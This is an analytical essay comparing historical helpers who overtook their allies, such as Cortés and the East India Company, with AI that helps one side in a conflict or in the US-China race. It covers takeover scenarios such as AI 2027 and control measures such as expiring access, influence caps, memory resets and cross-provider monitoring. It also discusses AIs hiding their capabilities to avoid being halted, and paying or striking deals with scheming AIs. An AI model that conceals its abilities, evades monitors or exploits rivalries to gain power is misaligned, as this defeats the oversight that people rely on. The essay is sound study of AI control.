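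The Tlaxcalans also had aims of their own, which are easy to miss in accounts centered on Cortés. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire. He points out that powerful states in the region usually taxed the people they defeated but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans seem to have expected the same of their new allies, but Spain was starting to build an empire that it would control directly. They may have judged the risk sensibly, given their experience with all their previous allies. A government could make the same mistake if it judged an AI by past experience with human allies or earlier software.

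Replies to Kokotajlo's talk stressed how slowly Spanish control grew. At first the Spaniards ruled through local elites and collected tribute through existing systems. This makes the conquest look less like a sudden takeover, but the Tlaxcalans' best chance to resist had still passed by August 1521, long before they felt most of the consequences.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company took over Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India, by helping one claimant to power after another. In 1757 Mir Jafar, a senior commander in Bengal's army, conspired with the Company to take the ruler's place. He held his troops back at the battle of Plassey, and the Company's small army won.

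| Year | What the Company did | What it acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | Made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal | Large payments and revenue from land near Calcutta |
| 1760 | Replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim | The revenue of three more districts |
| 1764 | Defeated Mir Qasim and two allied rulers at Buxar | Military supremacy in Bengal |
| 1765 | Made peace with the Mughal emperor | The right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |

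Mir Jafar owed the Company more than he could pay, which gave it a reason to replace him. His successor, Mir Qasim, saw the danger and took sensible steps to reduce his dependence on the Company. He moved his capital away from Calcutta, trained a new army on European lines and abolished the internal customs duties from which the Company's traders had claimed exemption. But he had already signed over the three districts. Their taxes meant the Company no longer needed him to keep paying it, and they helped to fund the army that defeated him.

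From 1798 the Company used a more formal arrangement, the subsidiary alliance, in which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops stationed in his territory and gave up independent dealings with other powers. The nizam (ruler) of Hyderabad accepted one that year and disbanded a force that French officers had trained for him. In 1799 he and the Company defeated their common rival, Mysore, and he received some of its land. In 1800, to pay for the Company's troops, he gave the Company everything he had gained from Mysore in that war and an earlier one.

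Hyderabad is perhaps the closest historical match to the five-premise argument. The nizam dismissed the soldiers who could have replaced his helper, lost the rival that might have balanced it, and then had to pay more. But his dynasty kept its throne until 1948, while Mysore's ruler died defending his capital. Although the helper made by far the largest relative gain, the nizam may still have been right to prefer that outcome to defeat.

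The East India Company eventually ruled 200 million people, according to The Week's *History repeating itself?* (2025), which quotes the politician Edmund Burke's description of it as "a state in the guise of a merchant". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worried in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment* that AIs might play people off against each other, as the Company did with India's provinces.

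The historian William Dalrymple argued in a 2026 essay, reported by Common Dreams, that the British government realised it had let the East India Company grow too powerful and clamped down. But when the Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858, it did not return Bengal to a local ruler. Whoever reins in a helper may keep what the helper took, so a faction whose AI had seized its factories could not count on the developer to return them if it regained control of the AI.

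### Helpers who stayed subordinate

Florence and Venice used hired captains for years without losing their independence. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli attributes Florence's escape to luck. One of its captains, the English knight John Hawkwood, never won the kind of victory that would have tested his loyalty. Others were busy watching each other or pursued ambitions elsewhere. Venice killed its captain Carmagnola because it had come to doubt him and was afraid either to keep him or to dismiss him.

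Better counterexamples come from soldiers whom one state rented to another. In 1746 Britain paid the German state of Hesse-Kassel for several thousand troops to help suppress the Jacobite rising in Scotland. Britain won, and the Hessians went home within months. They obeyed a foreign prince, which made them auxiliaries in Machiavelli's sense, the kind of helper he considered most dangerous. Britain rented far more Hessians for the American War of Independence, but it lost, so that war could not show whether they would have stayed loyal after a victory, which was Machiavelli's test.

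Swiss regiments served French kings for most of the time from the early 16th century to the Revolution without taking over France. In 1792 the king's Swiss Guards died defending his palace. In Milan, however, Swiss soldiers drove out the French in 1512, installed a duke who depended on them and took land south of the Alps, much of which is still Swiss.

| Helper | Main payment | Who could recall it | Result |
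|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards in Tlaxcala | Troops, supplies and a share of conquests | The Spanish authorities, whom Cortés defied | Overtook the Tlaxcalans |
| East India Company in Bengal | Money, then tax revenue | Directors in London, months away by ship | Overtook Bengal's rulers |
| Swiss in Milan | Money and territory | The Swiss cantons | Dominated the duke until 1515 |
| Hessians in Britain | Money | The ruler of Hesse-Kassel | Went home |
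| Swiss in France | Mostly money | The Swiss cantons | Stayed subordinate |

Soldiers can evidently threaten the faction they help even when their home state can recall them. The Swiss cantons had authority over their men in both Milan and France, but they wanted territory on the Milanese border and income from France. An AI's developer might be in the home state's position, and the faction is then safer only if the developer can control the AI and does not want the faction's assets. A misaligned AI that has escaped its developer's control is more like Cortés, who defeated the force that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him.

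Short service does not explain much either. It fits the Hessians, but the Swiss stayed in France for generations.

The form of payment separates the cases more neatly. The helpers who took power received land, taxes or armies, which they could use to support themselves, while those who stayed subordinate received money that the employer could stop paying. For an AI, the closest equivalents to land, taxes and armies are lasting access and infrastructure. But the form of payment may partly reflect the helper's existing strength, because only a helper that is already strong can insist on territory. Britain and France were also far stronger than the states that supplied their soldiers, and a strong employer can refuse to pay in land and survive a helper's betrayal.

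### What the cases can show about an AI

Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. Historians write more about helpers who seized empires than about regiments that took their pay and left. Machiavelli chose examples to support a warning and discounted the exceptions. He reasoned that a loyal captain who lost proves nothing and that one who won was lucky, so hardly any evidence could count against his warning.

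Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his conquerors. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and then found Afonso. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no comparable empires for the Spaniards to fail against. This is a fair defence of his claim that small forces can conquer large states, but it does not show how often a helper overtakes its ally, because that would require a list of helpers rather than conquerors.

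Luck is hard to rule out even in the success of conquerors. If a small force has a 90% chance of winning each battle and needs ten victories in a row, it has about a 35% chance of succeeding. Historians may later credit the forces that succeeded with strategic genius, even though those that failed were just as skilled. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too.

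AI differs from all these helpers in ways that help both sides. Cortés could not quickly replace a dead soldier, but an AI can run new copies of itself wherever it has enough computing power. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Kokotajlo said such copies would be much less diverse than any group of humans. He doubted that disunity among AIs would save people anyway, since the Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru while fighting among themselves.

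Copying also gives a government an advantage the Tlaxcalans lacked. The government can place a copy of its AI in a simulated victory and watch how the copy uses its new power. It can examine the AI's internal workings too, although neither method is reliable yet.

A government may also be able to switch its AI off. The Tlaxcalans had a roughly similar option in the summer of 1520, when the Spaniards were wounded, few and dependent on Tlaxcalan food. At least one Tlaxcalan leader wanted to kill them, but the council spared them because the Mexica were still dangerous. A government at war would have the same reason to leave its AI running, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

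## The argument over using AI to win the rivalry between the United States and China

Americans have argued since 2024 about whether their country should use AI to get decisively ahead of China. The faction receiving help would be the United States or a wider coalition of democracies, and the AI helping it would be far more capable than any that existed when the argument began.

### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's reply

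In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a strategy for such a coalition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called the strategy an "entente" and discussed it under peace and governance, one of the essay's five themes that EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) lists.

Under Amodei's plan, democracies would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. They would also offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to any country that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition. In bargaining terms, the stick lowers an adversary's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a deal, and the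 carrot raises what it gets by agreeing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

His case seems to need five premises.

1. Powerful AI will give whoever leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
2. Authoritarian states will build it even if democracies do not.
3. An authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one.
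4. Democracies can get ahead by building quickly and restricting chips.
5. They will stay in control of the AI they build.

Within days, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the fifth premise in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His argument has four premises.

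1. Companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it.
2. If the West races to build AGI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from the winner as well as the loser.
4. AI that people can control, which Tegmark calls tool AI, can deliver almost everything they now want from AGI.

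Tegmark meant this argument to persuade people whatever their geopolitical preferences, so he could concede that a Chinese lead would be terrible. Amodei compares democracies' gains with authoritarian states' gains, while Tegmark compares people's gains with machines' gains. In the extended version of Grieco's formula, Amodei gives more weight to the rival and Tegmark gives more weight to the AI.

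They also disagree about how likely people are to lose control. Suppose a democratic victory is worth 100, a Chinese victory 20, mutual restraint 70 and loss of control 0, and that a democratic coalition that races has an 80% chance of beating China. Racing is then worth 84 if the winner is certain to control its AI, and 84 × (1 − q) if the probability of losing control is q. That beats mutual restraint only if q is below about 17%. Someone who saw mutual restraint as a long standoff with China, worth only 40, would race at any q up to about 52%.

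The danger of a Chinese victory depends on q, because China's leaders could use AGI to dominate other countries only if they could control it. Two people who agree about how bad Chinese domination would be might therefore still disagree about the race.

Tegmark proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that met the standards, but could not release AGI until they had shown quantitatively that people could control it. He points out that regulators already require nuclear reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would have reason to press other countries to adopt them.

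A government would adopt these standards out of self-interest only if it shared Tegmark's view of the risk. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5% may think AGI is still worth pursuing. A regulator would also have to work out which systems count as tool AI, and a misaligned AI that behaves well in tests might pass.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a misaligned AI might benefit from the rivalry. China steals a model from the fictional company OpenBrain and is soon only months behind it. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of executives and officials could stop using Agent-4, but they keep using it because they fear China will overtake them.

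Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials come to trust it, and it uses the race with China to argue for its wider deployment. It gets military roles because China's AI is also designing weapons, and it gets factories to build the American weapons and robots. The two countries eventually make peace under a treaty that their AIs have arranged to benefit themselves. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone. In a second ending, the committee slows down, and researchers replace Agent-4 with models whose reasoning they can follow.

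China is never defeated in the first ending. The AI gains from the continuing rivalry, as Simmel's third party gains from a quarrel between two others. People willingly give it each asset because they are comparing themselves with China.

The scenario's events are invented. They show that its writers could connect the steps into a story they found plausible, but they aren't evidence that any of this will happen. If a disaster required five things to go wrong and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be only 17%, although other sequences could also end in disaster.

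### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) warned similarly against a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argued that the assumptions that make the race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower any rival, China has a reason to attack before the Americans finish building it. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power might also escape its makers' control. If it obeyed them, the few people in charge of it could threaten American democracy.

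They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. Suppose each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 1. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, racing alone would yield more than 4. If the risks of war and loss of control reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3, each country does better by holding back as long as it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If those risks reduce the payoff only to 3.9, each country has to be about 91% sure.

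The dispute between Amodei and Tegmark is therefore partly about which game the two countries are playing. Even if Tegmark is right, the two governments might not trust each other, because neither knows how the other sees the risks. If the Chinese government thought American warnings about AI were a trick to slow it down, it would keep racing, and the United States would then have reason to race too.

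### Reassuring the country that is behind

A country that builds powerful AI anyway can try to make its lead less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They present restraint as a way for the United States to avoid a preventive war, and compare it to Cold War decisions to design nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. They do not claim that restraint is the best option, and they cite Katzke and Futerman for another option, not building superintelligence at all.

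They distinguish two kinds of measure. A costly signal conveys information or changes incentives by imposing costs. One example is a public promise that the country would damage its reputation by breaking. A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling very difficult or impossible.

Costly signals run into what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, a version of the commitment problem. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking a promise. If trampling China would gain it 5 units today, the promise is credible today. If AI raises the gain to 500, the promise has almost no credibility, because an aggressive government would willingly make it now and break it later. There is also a type shift problem, because governments change and so do the people in them. Chinese officials might believe a president's promise and still doubt that the next president would keep it,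 or that anybody would stay restrained with so much power.

Reassurance is easier when the adversary is already uncertain. China might doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Americans would use it to trample China. Suppose China would start a preventive war if it put the chance of being trampled above 20%. If China gives each of the three a 50% chance, the combined chance of being trampled is 12.5%, and it does not attack. If China is certain of the first two, the United States has to convince it that the chance of Americans using the advantage to trample it is below 20%.

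These measures mainly address the American government's intentions, which matter much less if the AI is misaligned. China could trust Washington completely and still fear an AI that Washington did not control. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that developers give their models, but this would reassure China only if the models followed them. They also suggest hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, which might ease China's fears of both the American government and the AI.

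### Amodei's position in late 2026

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and some sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

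He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that they try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones to help improve future models.

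Amodei still rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still supported export controls, so the core of the entente survives. But he has changed his view of the fifth premise, and now treats control as something companies need more time to achieve. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference between this and Amodei's own recommendation to competition and investor pressure. The company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

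Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, estimated how much delay these waits would produce if they applied throughout the period of rapid progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following medians, with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
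|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. If the United States waited alone, the longer wait would use up about half of an eight-month lead over China by the second milestone, and might use up all of a four-month lead.

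Lifland thinks that AI development would have to slow down for many years to make the risk very small, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. Waiting 14 days for each of six further generations of models, a number he considers optimistic, would add up to 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

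Other critics think even this much caution gives up too much. The title of Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sums up one objection. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. That question is close to Katzke and Futerman's point, and Amodei's call for more time answers only part of it. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further on the day Amodei's second essay came out, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

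David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen reported his argument that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks was also worried about relative gains, but those of large AI companies over small ones.

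The objection is strongest against compulsory audits. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earned $20 million. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and so would mostly restrict the leading companies. Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's interest is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be wrong.

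In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By early December, Congress had passed none of the laws that Amodei wanted.

### Refusing help that the rival accepts

The best argument for accepting an AI's help is that refusing may not stop the AI from gaining power. In the earlier war, the government finishes 50 units worse off if the AI helps the rival instead. If the AI finishes with 40 units whichever side it helps, refusing its help doesn't limit its gains.

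The same reasoning applies to the race with China. Suppose that stopping alone would cut the United States' chance of finishing first from 80% to 20%. With the earlier values, stopping is worth 36 × (1 − q) and racing is worth 84 × (1 − q). If q, the risk of disaster, is the same in both cases, racing is better unless disaster is certain.

Tegmark would answer that a race raises q, because it makes both sides careless. But it would have to raise q a lot to make stopping alone the better choice. If China had a 30% chance of losing control when working without competition, stopping alone would be worth about 25, and racing would be worse only if it raised the risk above 70%. Tegmark might well accept a figure that high, since he thinks it highly unlikely that anybody will solve the problem in time. Someone who expected a race to raise the risk from 30% to 50% should prefer racing to stopping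 alone, but should still much prefer a deal in which both countries stop.

This case for accepting help depends on what the rival would do, and Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. If each government builds AGI only because it expects the other to, both take a risk that neither wanted. The case also justifies less speed than people often claim, because a country racing only to avoid defeat has no reason to go faster than its rival forces it to. Lifland accepts a race only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless. Even then, Lifland thinks the United States should proceed as slowly as it can without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

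To follow that advice, a government has to know how far behind its rival is. If it overestimated China's progress, it would give its AI more autonomy and more factories than it needs to. It may well make that mistake if it relies on a misaligned AI to analyse its intelligence about China.

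## Terms of help that limit what the AI gains

A faction that needs an AI's help too much to refuse it can still set terms. It might grant access that expires, buy from several suppliers, keep people who can do the same work, or compensate the AI with something it cannot use as a weapon. Most such terms make the help less useful during the conflict, so the faction has to decide how much it will reduce its chance of winning to keep the AI weaker afterwards.

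### Trading some chance of victory for a weaker AI

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the government and defeat is worth 20. Unlimited help gives the government an 80% chance of winning and the AI 30 more units of power. If the AI is misaligned, it later uses each of those units to take 2 units of value from the victorious government, or 60 in all. Limiting the help would halve the AI's gain to 15 units and the government's later loss to 30, but would lower the chance of winning to 70%.

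If q is the probability of misalignment, unlimited help is worth 84 − 48q and limited help is worth 76 − 21q. Limited help is better if q is above about 30%. The next table shows how far the chance of winning could fall before the limit stopped being worthwhile.

| Probability of misalignment | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 32% |

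A government that can survive defeat has more reason to set strict terms. If the war is over a border province and defeat is worth 60, a limit that lowers its chance of winning by ten points is worth imposing when q is above 15%. If defeat is worth nothing, q must be above 37%.

In the calculation, the loss grows in proportion to the AI's power. Suppose instead that the AI could take nothing until it had gained 20 units, and could then take 60. The limit would remove the danger and be worthwhile at any q above 17%. If 10 units were enough, the limit would only make defeat more likely, and the government should never impose it.

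A term that took effect on the day of victory would not lower the chance of winning. If it halved the AI's gain, help under that term would be worth 84 − 24q, which is better than unlimited help at any q above zero. But the government would have to enforce the term against an AI that already had all 30 units.

### Access that ends with the task

One such term is an expiry date. Administrators can give the AI a login that stops working on a set day unless somebody renews it. In the earlier estimate, the AI kept 13 of its 30 units after the government had taken back what it reasonably could. If its logins and its control of the factories expired automatically, it would keep only 6, which come from the software it had written and its knowledge of the government's defences.

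Expiry dates can interrupt work during the war. A government that has to renew 200 logins a week and misses 1% of them will cut off two working systems every week, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Officers will probably respond by renewing everything at once without checking whether each task is finished, and the expiry dates will then limit nothing. Some tasks, such as paying the army, also have no end date. An expiry date in a contract also cannot stop an AI that already controls a factory's weapons.

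### Caps on influence and memory resets

Expiring logins do not change how readily officers follow the AI's advice. Oberman examines two limits on this influence, using the model in which an adviser's messages increase a person's reliance on it. A cap keeps the probability that the person follows the advice below a fixed level, whatever the AI does. A reset returns that probability to a starting level after a set number of rounds, for example by wiping the AI's memory.

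A government might impose a cap by making commanders plan a certain share of operations without the AI. If they follow its advice at most 5% of the time and each decision stands alone, the AI can cost them at most 5% of what they could otherwise guarantee. The protection is much weaker when one bad decision affects later ones. Oberman's general limit on the loss is

e / (1 − γ)²

where e is the cap and γ is the weight on the next round relative to the current one. At a γ of 0.9, everything a person could achieve is worth 10 and the limit is 5, so a 5% cap rules out only losses of more than half. At a γ of 0.95, both figures are 20 and the cap guarantees nothing.

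A cap also cannot undo lasting damage. Oberman imagines a world with a good state and a permanent bad state. If the AI pushes towards the bad state in every round under a 5% cap, it has about an even chance of succeeding within 14 rounds and a 90% chance within 45. Similarly, if commanders follow the AI's advice to blow up a bridge or disband the army's reserve, neither a lower cap nor a reset will recover what they have lost.

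A reset removes the AI's reason to build reliance, because flattery is not worthwhile if the session ends too soon. In the earlier example, the longest safe session was 15 rounds for an AI with a γ of 0.95 and 11 rounds for one with a γ of 0.99. With that example's figures, no AI, however patient, gains by building reliance in a session of 11 rounds or fewer. A government would still need to know how quickly its AI's messages build reliance, which nobody has measured.

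However, wiping the AI's memory may not change the officer's habits. Oberman's result holds only if the officer's reliance on the AI returns to zero. An officer who starts every session ready to follow half of the AI's advice will keep following at least half, even after the AI's memory is wiped.

Oberman concludes that neither limit can replace the other. If a cap leaves room for reliance to grow, the AI still has a reason to increase it, and a reset does not limit the AI's influence within a session. Both limits make the AI less useful, because the cap blocks good advice along with bad and officers have to brief the AI again each time it forgets the state of the front. Checking the AI's influence once, before deployment, is no substitute, because its messages can change that influence later. Oberman also questions whether a cap can stay independent of AI across a whole society, since the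 people who enforce it use AI too.

### Keeping skills and rehearsing removal

Caps and resets do not restore skills that people have lost, so a faction has to protect its people's skills separately. In the earlier example, an army of 1,000 planners replaced a tenth of them each year and needed 400 who could work without AI. It can keep 400 indefinitely if 40 of each year's 100 recruits learn to plan by hand and keep practising, though those 40 will produce less than the others during the war.

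The reserve can also become too small even if everyone in it keeps their skills. If the AI lets the army run ten times as many convoys, 400 people who could once have planned a campaign may be unable to plan the current one.

The government can estimate its disagreement payoff, meaning how well it would do without the AI, by switching the AI off, at first for a day in one district and later for a week across a whole command. These rehearsals also uncover connections that nobody had recorded. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, partly because staff had to disconnect each integration separately. A government that has practised should be faster, which makes its threat to remove the AI more credible.

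Switching the AI off for one day a month reduces its output by about 3%, and possibly does far more harm if the enemy learns the date. A rehearsal this short will also miss slow failures, such as a payroll that nobody can run at the end of the month. A misaligned AI that expected a rehearsal could make it go badly by leaving systems in a state that only the AI understood. Officials might then conclude that they could never do without the AI.

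### Several independent providers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. The advice is mainly meant to guard against human plotters, but it also suits a government worried about the AI itself, because a government that can switch providers depends much less on any one of them.

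Suppose each of three models has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. A government that uses all three has a 27% chance of using at least one misaligned model, compared with 10% if it uses only one. But the chance that two or more are misaligned is only about 3%. Splitting the work is therefore sensible if the other two models could contain a disloyal one, but a mistake if a single model with a third of the army's drones could seize the capital.

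But the models may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures can become correlated when institutions share models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. If the three models were perfectly correlated, the chance that all of them were misaligned would be 10%, the same as for one model. The government would have paid for three sets of security approvals, and for systems that may work poorly together, and be no safer from misalignment.

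One provider's AI can also monitor another's. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A misaligned variant keeps what an aligned one would leave to people, so it spreads unless the expected penalty is at least as large. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of the resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is then 25%, which is enough to stop misaligned variants from spreading. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch a smaller share as misaligned variants spread, and misaligned variants take over once they exceed 20% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

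War makes all these arrangements harder to maintain, because generals will want to give everything to whichever model is best. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks that no one person could remove certain others, such as government oversight.

### What to track, and when to stop

Mohseni's other recommendations mostly concern what people should do while AI still needs them. One is to track both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and electricity it uses still depends on people. That dependence, together with the damage people could do, determines the largest share that an AI indifferent to people will leave them. The next table shows an illustrative path on which both the dependence and the potential damage decline.

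| Year | Output lost without people | Damage people could do | Most the AI will leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.25% | 11.25% |

If people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI, their leverage becomes too weak to secure that share in the fourth year. To identify that date, a government would have to test the AI's abilities and also track how much the AI needs that government in particular.

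Mohseni also recommends preserving the ability to penalize AI, because people will have no other leverage once AI no longer needs them. A government could do this by keeping every copy of its AI in data centres it can shut down. This arrangement would best protect the government from its AI, but it would also make the AI easier for the rival to destroy, because there would be fewer targets to bomb.

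Another recommendation is to build devices that commit the AI to future terms, and to do so while people can still halt its development, because a device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. In the two-period example, the AI gained 25 units by breaking its promise after the victory, so a device would have to impose a loss of more than that for breaking it. The AI had only 20 units before the war and could not have posted a bond that large. The government could instead place part of the AI's later earnings with a third party, provided the AI could not seize them. But Mohseni points out that if the third party relies on another AI to enforce the terms, the outcome depends on that AI's goals.

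A promise to halt any AI that reaches a certain level of capability would give capable AIs the reason to hide their abilities that Mohseni identified. Suppose an AI values continuing to operate at 100, it loses 30 by trying to hide its ability, and testers catch 60% of attempts. If it shows its ability, people halt it and it gets nothing. If it tries to hide, it has a 40% chance of continuing to operate, so it can expect 40 − 30, or 10. Testers would have to catch more than 70% of attempts to make honesty the better choice.

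An AI that shares people's goals has even more reason to hide its capabilities, because it also values the good it expects to do. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment. Mohseni advises against basing the decision on capability alone. A government could also use conditions it can check itself, such as how many planners can work by hand, who controls the factories and how the last rehearsal went. It could also reward an AI for revealing what it can do.

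### Paying the AI

The AI might use its payment against the faction, the same problem that arose with the land and taxes given to earlier helpers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely an AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Payments that rank high on both are the most likely to help it take over. A reward that the AI uses up immediately is safer but will not satisfy an AI with long-term ambitions.

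Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before, so that they prefer a small, likely payment to a risky rebellion. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w). The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is enough to keep it cooperating. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day, which adds almost nothing to its power. A risk-neutral AI would demand more than half of the universe's resources.

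Limits on the AI's gains would make these payments even cheaper. If the limits cut its chance of a successful rebellion to 30%, the required offer would fall to about $89. But no payment works once the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, and Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be that confident. The proposal also requires developers to give the AI the right attitude to risk after failing to give it the right goals. Forethought thinks this is easier because a wide range of risk attitudes would work. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would still cooperate for about $3.94 million.

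Under other proposals, a developer would pay an AI to reveal its misalignment. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and colleagues consider an AI that secretly works against its developer but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Newer models will soon replace it, and their goals may differ from its, so it has few good alternatives to a deal. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This delay would also keep the AI from spending the money on a takeover in the meantime.

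Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests offering an AI $1 billion for convincing evidence of misalignment, which it could spend on anything that did not increase the risk of a takeover. Finnveden expects most of the benefit of such deals to come from information rather than labour. In the earlier example of help in stages, the government lost 25 units by handing over its factories, so a timely warning could be worth that much.

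However, the size of the payment can create a bad incentive. Finnveden considers promising to pay each AI enough that it does not regret having helped. Under that promise, a ruthless AI would receive more than one with scruples, because it would have given up more by cooperating.

### Whether either side would keep a deal

An AI has good reasons to doubt such offers. Its developers control almost everything it sees, and they can wipe its memory after it has revealed what they wanted to know. In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden adds that developers may test AIs in so many invented situations that an AI would mistake a real offer for another test. To address this, Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that companies adopt a policy on when they intend to be honest with their AIs. If they do so early, discussion of the policy could enter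 later models' training data, though the models would still have to believe that the companies meant it.

Distrust greatly increases how much people must offer an AI to make a deal. Finnveden imagines people offering an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will keep their promise, and the AI halves its estimate of that chance because it doubts its evidence, the offer is worth only 12.5% of future resources to it. That might deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much to prevent so small a risk.

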